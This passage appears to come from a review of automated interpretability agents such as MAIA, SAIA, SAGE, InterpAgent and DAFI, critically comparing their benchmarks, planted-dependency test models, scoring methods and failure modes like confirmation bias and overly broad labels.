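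The researchers first used a standard statistical method to pick the 50 most informative units, then used MAIA to decide whether each one responded to a breed or to a background. MAIA often tested a unit by generating images of all four breeds against different backgrounds. It kept 22 units, and a simple classifier using only those reached 83.7% accuracy.

| Units used | Number | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
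| All | 512 | 0.731 |
| Most informative, chosen statistically | 50 | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 0.705 |
| Smaller statistical choice | 22 | 0.757 |
| Chosen by MILAN | 23 | 0.786 |
| Chosen by one-pass labelling with GPT-4V | 23 | 0.690 |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 0.837 |

The comparison with one-pass GPT-4V is the most informative, because both methods use the same model but only MAIA runs experiments. Without experiments, GPT-4V did no better than random choice. MAIA also matched a classifier that the researchers tuned on balanced data, where breeds and backgrounds no longer went together. That classifier scored 0.830 with 147 units, but 0.865 with 22 units.

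Two features of the task favoured MAIA. Its prompt defined "spurious" and "selective" units, which alerted MAIA that a unit might respond to something other than a breed, though the prompt did not name the cue. The Spawrious pictures also came from an earlier version of Stable Diffusion, the model MAIA used to generate its own pictures, so MAIA's pictures probably resembled the training data more closely than they would for a classifier trained on photographs. The experiment shows that an agent can separate a concept from its background when it has suitable tools and a warning to check, which it does not receive in ordinary labelling.

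### Where the descriptions stop predicting

The averages for whole models hide large differences between layers. In this table for ResNet-152, the first number in each pair is the average activation on pictures that should excite the unit if its description is right, and the second is the average on neutral pictures.

| Part of ResNet-152 | Units | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10 | 7.23 / 3.38 | 7.28 / 3.53 | 7.83 / 3.16 |
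| Block 1 | 15 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| Block 2 | 20 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 1.02 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.95 |
| Block 3 | 25 | 1.28 / 0.72 | 1.28 / 0.70 | 2.59 / 0.58 |
| Block 4 | 30 | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |

MAIA's descriptions separate the two sets of pictures well in the last block (7.10 against 1.74) but hardly at all in the first (0.78 against 0.69). MAIA's advantage over MILAN comes almost entirely from the last block, and MILAN's gap between the two sets is slightly larger in the first convolution. The pattern is the same in CLIP, with 2.10 against 2.07 in the first block and 4.90 against 1.39 in the last.

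The results for DINO are less regular. MAIA's descriptions fail in the third layer (0.81 against 0.87), work very well in the ninth (6.31 against −0.81) and separate the sets only modestly in the eleventh (−1.41 against −1.84). Rott Shaham and colleagues report an overall neutral average of 0.54 for MAIA in DINO, but the neutral values in these rows average about −0.22 when weighted by the number of units, so the rows are safer to use. The researchers also sampled more units from later layers because those have more interpretable features, and this raises MAIA's overall averages.

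Early units may respond to patterns that people have no good words for. Alternatively, the descriptions may be adequate and the test pictures unsuitable. DALL-E 3 generates whole scenes, and nearly every scene contains edges, corners and patches of texture. Suppose a unit responds to fine diagonal lines and is described that way. A neutral picture of a red bus may well have diagonal lines in a reflection or a radiator grille. If the scoring uses the same measure as System, which is the highest activation anywhere in the picture, one such patch is enough to give the neutral picture a high score.

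The experts' results suggest that GPT-4V's reasoning was not the only obstacle. In the first block, pictures expected to excite a unit, based on the experts' descriptions, produced *lower* activations than neutral pictures (0.46 against 0.64). The experts labelled only a quarter of the units, about four in this block, so the result could be due to chance, but they had similar trouble in the second block and in the first two blocks of CLIP. The first convolution complicates both accounts, because all three methods' descriptions work there even though it comes earlier in the network. Perhaps its units respond to properties such as colour, which are easy to name and to control in a generated picture.

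Each unit's activations on its exemplars would help settle this. If the exemplars in the first block averaged 5, then pictures averaging 0.78 would clearly have missed what the units respond to. If the exemplars averaged only 1, no description could have produced a large gap.

### Describing the visual neurons of monkeys

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to test whether selectivity for low-level features is hard to describe in words. It gives written descriptions of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, two areas of the macaque visual cortex. V1 neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an edge at a certain angle, as decades of independent experiments have established. V4 neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

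The researchers tested images on "digital twins" rather than showing new pictures to the monkeys. These twins are networks trained on recordings from the animals to predict each neuron's response to any image. The researchers used them to screen 1.2 million ImageNet images and selected the 15 predicted to excite each neuron most. For each neuron that is active even at rest, they also selected the 15 images predicted to suppress it most.

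Gemini 3.0 Pro then wrote a long caption for every selected image and summarized each set of captions as a hypothesis. Lad and colleagues used captions because vision-language models tend to focus on objects and scenes, and struggle to find a low-level property that many pictures share. They prompted the model to use concrete visual terms, so that it would describe a dark, glossy sphere with a bright highlight rather than "an eye". This is a precaution against rationalized explanations, since a glossy button would fit the first description but not the second.

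To test a hypothesis, Gemini wrote 15 picture prompts based on it, and another model, Imagen 4.0, made the pictures. Software rotated each picture through every angle, shifted and resized it slightly, and kept the version with the highest predicted response, or the lowest if the hypothesis was about what suppresses the neuron. A hypothesis succeeded if its best picture landed in the extreme 5% of the neuron's responses to the ImageNet images.

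| Area and hypothesis | Success | Random images after the same search |
|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% |

For pictures meant to excite the neurons, the hypotheses did as well in V1 as in V4, which counts against the idea that low-level selectivity cannot be described in words. But this test is more lenient than MAIA's, because it takes the best picture after a search, whereas MAIA's score averages seven pictures exactly as generated. If each of 15 independent pictures had only a 20% chance of reaching the top 5%, at least one would do so 96% of the time. The random images do not seem to have been searched in the same way. Even without rotation, a set of 15 would include one in the top 5% about 54% of the time, so the 8.8% and 8.1% cannot be rates for the best of 15. The hypotheses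 clearly carry information about the neurons, but probably less than the table suggests.

The rotation matters most in V1, whose neurons are sharply tuned to orientation. Lad and colleagues searched all angles because the image generator could not produce an edge at a particular neuron's preferred angle. The description "a high-contrast edge" can therefore succeed for many V1 neurons, because the search supplies the angle that distinguishes one from another. A stricter control would have used images made from a different neuron's description.

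Lad and colleagues also measured how similar each pair of neurons was by comparing the activity that the neurons' top images produced across the whole population. They then repeated the measurement with the pictures made from the descriptions. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. Chance would give a correlation near zero, so the descriptions do distinguish V1 neurons from one another, but less well than they distinguish V4 neurons.

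Both accounts of MAIA's early layers are probably partly right. Words can describe the kind of pattern that a low-level unit responds to, and MAIA's descriptions of early units might have scored much better with a search over angles and sizes. But the exact angle or spacing is hard to put into words, and a description without these details does not distinguish the unit from its neighbours. Lad and colleagues likewise cannot tell whether the weak suppressive result in V1 comes from language, from the image generator or from the wide variety of pictures that fail to excite a V1 neuron.

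Their success rates also depend on the digital twins, which they had not yet checked against live recordings of responses to the new pictures. They kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The captioner, the image generator and the V4 twin were all trained on pictures much like those in ImageNet, so their results may be consistent with one another without matching the monkey's brain. The method also writes each description in a single pass, whereas MAIA can revise a description after a failed prediction.

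### Failed edits and early stopping

MAIA's ability to revise helps only if its experiments are sound. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that InstructPix2Pix, when told to remove an object, sometimes left it in place, removed the wrong one, or changed too much or too little of the picture. Stable Diffusion had trouble leaving things out and could draw a flag when asked for a flagpole without one.

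When an edit fails to remove the bow tie, the response stays high and a correct label looks wrong. An edit that removes the tie but also blurs the face may lower the response because of the blurred face, which makes a wrong label look right. MAIA's manual includes an instruction to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt for the bow tie, because they work more reliably than removals. But the unit may also respond to whatever the replacement adds.

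The remaining warnings are about MAIA's judgment. In one run, it generated an underwater scene that activated a unit more strongly than any of the exemplars. It then stopped and wrote a description specific to that picture, without testing whether a more general one would fit. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and also warn about conclusions drawn from small samples. The log's instruction may encourage both errors, since it calls for more experiments only when activations are low. Even an accurate description from the blind describer would not show MAIA that one picture is too few. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision, and that its failure to find a problem does not mean there is none.

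## Agents tested where the right answer is known

To measure how often an agent reports a familiar story instead of the right explanation, researchers need test models whose workings they know, like the synthetic neurons that Rott Shaham and colleagues built. They can create such a model by giving it a *planted dependency*, which means deliberately making its output depend on a particular feature. For example, they could build an apron detector that responds fully only when a man is wearing the apron. If an agent reports that the detector prefers women, the agent is wrong and its error follows a stereotype. Repeating the test with many such models gives an error rate.

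The planted answer has to differ from the one people would guess. Suppose an agent finds the dependency by experiment in 70% of the models and guesses the stereotype in the other 30%. It scores 100% if every planted dependency matches a stereotype, so its guesses go undetected, but 70% if every one contradicts a stereotype. The difference between its scores on the two kinds of model measures how much the agent relies on what it expected to find.

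### Hidden functions with exceptions

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built the first large benchmark of this kind. Earlier collections were tiny, such as the 19 artificial neuron puzzles that Bills and colleagues used. FIND has 2,275 functions, and an agent can learn about each one only by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. The functions fall into four groups:

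- 1,000 functions on numbers, such as a straight line or a sine wave. Some have added noise, and some behave differently inside a hidden interval.
- 1,000 functions on strings of letters, such as reversing a word and then replacing one of its letters.
- 200 artificial neurons that score how closely a word relates to a topic, such as road transport, or to either of two topics.
- 75 factual relations, such as country to capital. Of these, 50 have a planted exception, so that the function might return "undefined" for every country in South America.

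The last two groups run on Vicuna-13B, an open language model given a hidden instruction. For the topic neurons, the output is the probability Vicuna assigns to "1" (related) rather than "0".

The agent in the main experiments was GPT-4 with a command for calling the function. In one run, it began with unrelated words and found that "car" scored 0.98 while "cat", "tree" and "house" scored close to zero. It then tried "bicycle" (0.41), "airplane" (0.00), "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (0.00), and later "motorcycle" (0.95) and "helicopter" (0.00). It concluded that the function selects ground transportation vehicles. The planted topic was road transport, so this answer was nearly right but too broad, which the agent could have noticed from the low score for "train".

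Schwettmann and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. For numbers and strings, the agent wrote code, and they compared the code's output with the real function's. For descriptions in words, a second language model read the description and picked which of three examples came from the function, repeating this ten times per function. Guessing would score 0.33. The table gives GPT-4's results on this multiple-choice test, including a condition in which it ran no experiments and only read ten sample inputs, two of them relevant to the function.

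| Type of function | Samples only | Experiments only | Samples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic neurons | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Factual relations | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

For topic neurons, experiments alone led to much worse descriptions than the samples did. The agent tended to start with words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a neuron for arachnids. Once it had relevant samples, further experiments improved its descriptions of relations but not of topics. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

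The planted exceptions are the most direct test of whether the agent settles for a familiar explanation. In almost every case, it missed the exception and described only the ordinary rule, such as "maps countries to capitals", even though it was told in the prompt that the rule might fail for some inputs and was asked to describe them. The multiple-choice test hardly penalized this omission, because only two of the ten questions covered the exception. A description that ignored the exception could still score 0.8 or more, and relations with exceptions scored slightly higher on average than relations without them.

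Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that the agent tried too few inputs, and Rott Shaham gives the same reason in MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*. This explanation is more convincing for small exceptions than for large ones. A random sample of ten countries would include none from South America about half the time, but it would include none from Asia only about 6% of the time, because Asia has roughly a quarter of the world's countries. The agent may have tried very few countries, or it may have seen "undefined" and treated it as a glitch. Vicuna did make mistakes, since it applied the relations correctly only about 91% of the time. The transcripts are public, so somebody could count how often the agent saw an exception and left it out.

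The scores are now out of date because they describe language models from 2023, including Llama-2 models that often invented a function's outputs without calling it. Agents now also have tools for looking inside the subject model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks whether a model's activity encodes gender, then alters the activity to see whether the model uses that information.

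### An agent that checks its own conclusion

SAIA, like FIND's agent, works only with inputs and outputs, but it has to test its conclusion before it can stop. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues introduced it in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. It examines image classifiers and object detectors to find out what, besides the object itself, raises or lowers the model's score. For instance, a vase detector might give higher scores to vases that hold flowers.

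SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its backbone, the language model that plans and interprets the experiments. In the hypothesis-testing stage, it experiments on the subject model much as MAIA does. The prompt contains instructions to list several hypotheses and test all of them, along with kinds of bias to consider: the setting; the race, gender or age of people in the picture; technical properties such as lighting; and other spurious features. The stage ends when SAIA states a conclusion.

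In the self-evaluation that follows, a separate language model reads the conclusion and writes 20 image prompts, all of which include the object. Ten also include the attribute that SAIA named, so their images should score high, and ten leave it out, so their images should score low. An image generator makes the images, and the subject model scores them. If the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, SAIA stops and reports its conclusion.

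Otherwise, SAIA moves on to reflection. It receives the 20 pictures and ten exemplars with their scores, and the prompt presents SAIA's own conclusion as the proposal of "a fellow scientist". SAIA must then group the high-scoring pictures, whichever set they came from, look for what they share and write a new list of hypotheses to test. The cycle can run for up to ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four. If no conclusion passes, SAIA returns the one that best matched the subject model's scores.

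A workshop poster by Li and colleagues shows a run on a suit detector. SAIA first concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings, a plausible guess from pictures of people in suits. It rejected this explanation during self-evaluation, when some corporate pictures scored low and others scored high. SAIA then tested the viewing angle and the wearer's gender, and concluded that the detector relied on men wearing the suit, which is also a familiar association. Three of the new pictures with men scored 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and three that were expected to score low scored 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17.

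### How the test models work

Li and colleagues built 130 test models, each combining two existing networks. An object detector, Grounding DINO, looks for the object and gives a score *D*. An attribute detector then checks for the planted attribute. The attribute detector is FairFace for a person's age or gender and SigLIP, which matches images with text, for everything else. The attributes include colours, materials, backgrounds and states, such as whether an umbrella is open.

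A discount factor, α, sets how strongly the model depends on the attribute. The paper's account of it is inconsistent. The main text describes multiplying the score by α when the attribute is missing, but adds that a higher α means a stronger reliance. Multiplying by 0.9 would barely change the score, so both cannot be true. The appendix does not settle the matter, because it labels α = 1.0 "no discount" and yet reports that performance collapses once α exceeds 0.5. The poster gives a formula that fits the experiments, in which α = 0.9 is the strong setting:

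- object and attribute both present: score = *D*
- object present, attribute missing: score = (1 − α) × *D*
- object missing: a random score between 0 and 0.1

For a bird detector that depends on a beach background, with *D* = 0.80, the scores are as follows.

| Picture | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bird on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bird elsewhere | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| No bird | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

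At α = 0.9, a bird in a forest scores about the same as a forest with no bird. At α = 0.5, the difference is smaller and easier to confuse with the detector's normal variation between pictures.

If the bird is the claimed concept and the beach is the cue, this is joint dependence, as in the invented unit B. The interaction is then α × *D*. SAIA therefore needs cue-changing edits, which keep the bird and change the background.

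### What reflection adds

Li and colleagues mainly use a *predictiveness score* to evaluate descriptions. They generate ten pictures that should score high according to a description and ten that should score low, sort the subject model's actual scores into high and low, and count how many match. SAIA's average predictiveness score rose over the rounds towards the average for the correct descriptions, and stronger dependencies gave higher predictiveness scores than weaker ones.

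SAIA also beat a description based only on exemplars, a MAIA-like agent without reflection, and the best of ten runs of that agent. The agent without reflection had the same backbone and tools as SAIA, so these cannot explain the difference. Repeated attempts alone cannot explain it either, since SAIA beat the best of ten runs.

But SAIA has an advantage on the predictiveness score because it uses almost the same test to decide when to stop. Comparing descriptions with the planted answer avoids this problem. GPT-4 was given the correct description and chose between SAIA's description and a rival's. At α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the rival, where 50% would be a tie. Reflection therefore seems to bring descriptions modestly closer to the truth.

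### Reversed dependencies

The appendix lists 30 models with familiar demographic dependencies. Detectors for aprons, handbags and dresses respond more strongly when the object appears with a woman, and detectors for ties, suits and guitars when it appears with a man. Laptop and skateboard detectors respond more strongly with young people, and glasses and hat detectors with older people. Another 30 models detect the same objects with the dependency reversed, so the apron detector responds more strongly with men and the tie detector with women. Because both sets of models use the same objects, a difference between the sets cannot come from some objects being easier to detect or draw.

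SAIA's descriptions scored lower on the reversed models than on the familiar ones, at both α = 0.5 and α = 0.9. Their scores improved with more rounds of reflection. The agent can therefore find dependencies that contradict a stereotype, but less reliably than ones that match it.

The average does not show how often SAIA reported the stereotype. On the reversed apron detector, the description "prefers women" would score close to 0% if the contrasting pictures showed men, because its predictions would all be backwards. An irrelevant description, such as "prefers striped aprons", would score about 50%, and the correct description would score close to 100%. An average of 90% could mean that one run in ten named the wrong gender, or that two in ten named something irrelevant. Comparing each conclusion with the planted attribute would give the actual count.

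With self-evaluation, SAIA should rarely get a detector's gender bias backwards. If it reports that an apron detector responds more strongly to women, but pictures of women score 0.08 and pictures of men score 0.80, the mistake is easy to see. The remaining errors may more often be descriptions that leave out gender and mention something else, such as a kitchen.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is the backbone's priors, meaning the expectations a language model acquires in training. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet associates aprons with women, it may be slow to propose that a detector responds more strongly to men. This is plausible, but the prompt already named gender as something to check, and a single comparison of men and women in aprons would show the direction of the effect. For priors to be the cause, they would have to keep SAIA from making that comparison or distort its interpretation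 of the result.

The image generator could also affect SAIA's results, because Li and colleagues found that it almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". They tested this with a tie detector that depends on the wearer being a man. They replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" or "a woman", varying the share that said "a man" from none to all. SAIA found the dependency every time but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men, which makes sense because gender never varies if every wearer is a man.

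When a detector depends on women, a generator that draws men by default creates the easier situation, where the pictures go against the dependency. Taken at face value, this experiment is evidence against the generator being the reason SAIA has more trouble with reversed models, though it covers only one detector.

The generator may still lower the final scores. If it draws men in dresses badly, even a correct description of a reversed dress detector will score poorly. Li and colleagues scored the correct descriptions only for the benchmark as a whole. Separate scores for the familiar and reversed models would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring. ImageNet, the source of the exemplars, may also contain few men in dresses, which would give SAIA less evidence to work from.

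### How to test for the backbone's priors

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a method that would suit this question. Its authors wanted to know how far agents rely on experimental evidence, so they mixed each tool's real result with a randomly shuffled copy:

reported result = (1 − λ) × real result + λ × shuffled result

The paper calls the noise level α, but this section uses λ to avoid confusion with the discount factor. At λ = 0, the agent sees the real results, and at λ = 1, it sees only shuffled ones. The paper applies this method to agents that explain components of a language model, but SAIA's picture scores could be shuffled in the same way. The exemplars would also have to be replaced with random pictures of the object, because the real exemplars would reveal the dependency even if the scores were completely shuffled.

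At λ = 1, the results would contain no information about the apron detector. If SAIA still named women in most runs, the answer would have to come from its expectations or from the pictures themselves. At intermediate noise levels, an agent influenced by its priors should keep naming the right gender for familiar models after it has begun to fail on reversed ones, whereas the accuracy of an agent without such priors should fall at the same rate on both.

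To test whether the backbone or the image generator causes the gap between familiar and reversed models, researchers could give SAIA a fixed set of photographs with equal numbers of men and women wearing each object. If the gap disappeared, the generator or the exemplars would be the likelier cause. If it remained, they could swap only the backbone.

Researchers could also prompt each backbone in advance for the gender it associates with each object, then check whether SAIA does worst on the objects with the strongest associations. The benchmark would allow this because it includes objects with strong gender stereotypes, such as dresses, and objects with weak ones, such as books.

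### Two attributes at once

Li and colleagues built ten more models that each depend on two attributes. Five require both attributes. For example, one bench detector responds fully only to wooden benches on a beach. For the other five, either attribute is enough, so a bench detector of this kind would respond to a wooden bench in an office or a metal bench on a beach. The table shows how many of the two attributes each agent found. In the table, "MAIA" means the version with SAIA's tools and backbone but no reflection.

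| Rule and agent | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND), MAIA | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both needed (AND), SAIA | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Either suffices (OR), MAIA | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either suffices (OR), SAIA | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the AND models and 20% of the OR models, while the agent without reflection never found both. There were only five models of each kind, so the 95% confidence intervals for SAIA's results are wide, at 28% to 99% for the AND models and 1% to 72% for the OR models. SAIA's lead on the AND models is probably real, since chance would produce a difference that large only about 5% of the time, but its lead on the OR models comes from a single model.

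Self-evaluation works well for the AND models because it reveals when SAIA has found only one of the two conditions. If a detector responds to benches that are both wooden and on a beach, but SAIA concludes only that it prefers wooden benches, some of the ten pictures that should score high will show wooden benches in parks or offices, and these will score low. For an OR model, the same conclusion would pass easily, because every wooden bench scores high and other benches score low unless they happen to be on a beach.

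Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. That can explain only one of the four failures on OR models, because in the other three it found neither attribute. They also report that SAIA had trouble isolating the attributes and sometimes named something that usually accompanies them. It concluded that the bench detector gave higher scores to "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Park benches are often wooden and a beach is a natural setting, so the description would fit many of the high-scoring pictures. The researchers could recognize this as a rationalized explanation because they had written the rule.

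### From test models to trained ones

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models with nothing planted in them, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. They checked its conclusions on photographs with and without the attribute it had named. Each pair of numbers gives the average score with the attribute, then without it.

| Model and object | Attribute named by SAIA | Generated pictures | Photographs |
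|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Angled or rear view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

The differences all go in the predicted direction. For YOLOv8 they are much larger on photographs, while for CLIP they are smaller on photographs. In a fifth case, CLIP's response to wine glasses, the photographs averaged 0.21 and 0.20. Photographs taken at crosswalks also differ from other street scenes in ways SAIA did not name, such as the size and visibility of the pedestrians, so the large gap for pedestrians may not come from the crosswalk alone.

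The full wording of SAIA's conclusions sometimes goes further than its pictures can support. On the poster, SAIA explains CLIP's response to teachers by saying that the model relies on "authority signals in conventional classroom settings" rather than on actual teaching. The pictures can show that a classroom raises the score, but to show that authority matters, SAIA would have needed pictures of classrooms where the teacher has no authority.

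## Agents that experiment on features in language models

MAIA and SAIA both depend on image generators, which sometimes draw the wrong thing. An agent that studies a language model can write its test inputs itself, so the subject model receives exactly the words the agent chose. A test takes one pass through the subject model and returns the unit's activation on every token, which also lets the agent see which word produced a response.

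In text, removing a concept usually means removing its words too. Taking the dog out of "The dog barked at the postman" means changing "dog" and probably "barked", so a lower response could come from losing the concept or the words. The cell *a*(0,1), for text with the cue but without the concept, is easy to fill only when the words have another use. "Lock", for instance, can mean a door lock or a programming technique. For concepts without such a word, researchers can insert words typical of the concept into unrelated text or paraphrase the original, as Ma, Liang and colleagues do with supposed reasoning features.

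### SAGE and the word "can't"

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an agent of the same name for explaining SAE features. GPT-5 fills every role in the agent, with different prompts. As the explainer, it reads the ten strongest exemplars and proposes several explanations, at least one of which should state what will not activate the feature. The paper's setup specifies four explanations, but the paper later gives ten as the default.

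SAGE then tests each explanation in a loop. A designer writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, the subject model processes it, and an analyzer compares the activation with the prediction. The analyzer chooses one of four outcomes:

- *Accept*: the activation is strong, as predicted.
- *Reject*: repeated tests have failed.
- *Refine*: the prediction was partly right, so SAGE rewrites the explanation and tests it again.
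- *Refute*: the result contradicts the prediction, so SAGE writes a different text to find out why.

Despite its name, "refute" keeps an explanation, and only "reject" removes one. These rules are instructions to GPT-5 rather than numerical thresholds, so the same activation might count as "strong" for one feature and "partial" for another. When the loop ends, a reviewer checks that each explanation has had at least two or three tests. The reviewer can request more tests up to three times, and then GPT-5 combines the accepted explanations into a final one.

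The loop mostly runs *positive tests*, which use inputs that the explanation says should activate the feature. A positive test can expose a label that is too broad. For example, feature 24625 in layer 23 of Qwen3-4b, a small open language model, had a one-pass label on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels. The label was English negative contractions that use "n't". SAGE tried "won't" in its second test and "don't" in its tenth, and neither activated the feature. Its final explanation was that the feature responds to the "'t" in "can't". If the exemplars all contained "can't", they fitted both explanations equally well, and the explainer chose the grammatical category. Tests with "cannot" and "unable to" would show whether the feature also depends on the idea of inability.

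Another of Han and colleagues' examples is more like the case of the dogs and fur. Neuronpedia described a feature in GPT-OSS-20b as responding to land-based contexts such as habitats, ecosystems and planets. According to SAGE, it responds to the word "terrestrial" and the fragment "restrial", and weakly to "aquatic" when the two words are in the same list. SAGE's account of a feature in Qwen3-4b includes "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster", a grouping that matches no familiar concept.

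Testing a feature only on texts that fit its label cannot expose every wrong label. Suppose a feature responds to the word "lock" but is labeled "code that prevents two parts of a program from changing the same data at once". Nearly every text written to fit that label will contain "lock", so the label will pass. SAGE checked for this problem in a Gemma-2-2b feature that responded to locking code in Python, C++ and Java. It tested the feature with "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature stayed inactive. This test could have refuted the explanation that the feature responds to locking code, but did not.

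Han and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate SAGE, and they do not report how many one-pass labels the tests overturned. They compare average scores for 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. For *generative accuracy*, a language model writes sentences from the explanation alone. A sentence succeeds if the feature's highest activation on it exceeds half of the feature's maximum on the exemplars. *Predictive accuracy*, like the score of Bills and colleagues, is a correlation between predicted and real activations, measured on existing text that the explainer has not seen. The scores in the table are averages over the four layers.

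| Subject model | Generative: one-pass | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: one-pass | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

SAGE almost doubles generative accuracy, but this metric is a positive test, the kind SAGE uses to accept its explanations. It also favours narrow labels, since sentences containing "terrestrial" will score well even if the feature responds to several other words the label omits. Predictive accuracy is less similar to SAGE's own procedure, and it rises by 0.07 overall and only 0.02 in Qwen3-4b. Predictive accuracy varied little with the number of starting explanations, from 0.648 with five to 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen.

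### Matched controls and a label that missed French

SAGE's main loop leaves negative controls largely to the reviewer. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) includes them in every test. Its system, InterpAgent, has two loops. One finds features worth explaining. It takes groups of prompts, such as prompts in Spanish and prompts in other languages, and looks for features that are more active in one group. A language model then screens the candidates. For Arabic and Hebrew, it kept 6 of 3,394 candidates.

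The other loop explains a feature that the first loop or a user has supplied. It considers several hypotheses at once. For each, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not, then measures the activations. It ranks the hypotheses on seven scores and revises them based on their weakest scores. Two of the scores, Cohen's *d* and a significance test, compare activations on the two sets of prompts. The others rely on a language model's judgment or on similarity between texts. If two hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, the system reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

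The controls exposed a poor label for feature 9004 in layer 0 of a Gemma-2 model. The one-pass label described expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly in technology and troubleshooting. Prompts written to fit that label activated the feature no more than the controls did (*d* = 0.00). InterpAgent's revised labels all mention informal French, and the best reached *d* = 2.53. The explainer had described the exemplars' subject matter but missed their language.

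The wrong label had done well on some of the other scores. A language model that used it to sort sentences by whether they activate the feature reached an F1 of 0.89. But when a language model rated how well each label fitted examples that activate the feature, it gave the wrong label 0 out of 10 and the French labels between 4 and 6.

The results on the agent's own prompts were erratic. Four revised labels described nearly the same feature, informal French in discussions of technology, but their values of *d* were 2.24, 2.53, −0.72 and 1.39, so one of them did no better than the wrong label. With so few prompts in each set, the result evidently depends heavily on which sentences the agent writes. All four labels also kept the technology topic from the original. Testing prompts in informal French about cooking would show whether the topic matters.

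Across many features, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a revised label ranked above the one-pass label:

| Model writing the labels | Features | Revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

These win rates overstate the benefit of revision because the one-pass label competed against as many as four revised labels. If all five were equally good and chance decided the ranking, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and with GPT-4o mini the one-pass label won nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. The 80% figure would be lower if some runs stopped early and produced fewer revisions. But the seven scores also guided the revisions, which favors the revised labels. A fairer test would compare only the final label with the one-pass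 label, on fresh prompts. The experiments did overturn a wrong label for the French feature, but the win rates are not evidence that they usually improve labels.

### Near misses and changes to the feature itself

InterpAgent can also change a feature directly instead of changing the text. When it amplified a Spanish-language feature, Gemma-2-2b continued "Hello, my name is" with Carlos and the University of Costa Rica instead of Michael and the University of Iowa. Such interventions are optional in InterpAgent but a standard part of DAFI, the agent in Liu, Li and colleagues' *From Input to Output* (2026).

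DAFI writes three explanations for each feature. One describes the inputs that activate it, one describes what it makes the subject model more likely to write, and one connects the two. To test the input explanation, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and "boundary" prompts that are close in meaning but outside the explanation's scope. *Activation coverage* is the share of the first set that activates the feature, and *boundary rejection* is the share of the boundary prompts that do not. If either is below 80%, DAFI revises the explanation, for up to ten rounds.

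Boundary prompts can expose a label that is too narrow, because a feature with a wider scope will also respond to prompts just outside the label. They are less suited to exposing a reliance on particular words. For the label "locks in code", a boundary prompt might concern database transactions and never mention a lock. A feature for the word "lock" would not respond, as the label predicts, so the test would miss the error. The door-lock prompt in SAGE's test is better suited to finding it, because it uses the same word with a different meaning.

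Liu and colleagues scored labels from DAFI and SAGE on 100 features from Gemma-2-2B. DAFI's labels achieved 91.6% coverage and 91.2% rejection, while SAGE's achieved 84.6% and 72.8%. More than a quarter of the near misses for SAGE's labels therefore activated features that they should not have activated according to those labels. DAFI has an advantage in this comparison because it revises its labels using the same scores. Further rounds improved the weaker of DAFI's two scores for 35% of 250 features and left it unchanged for 64%.

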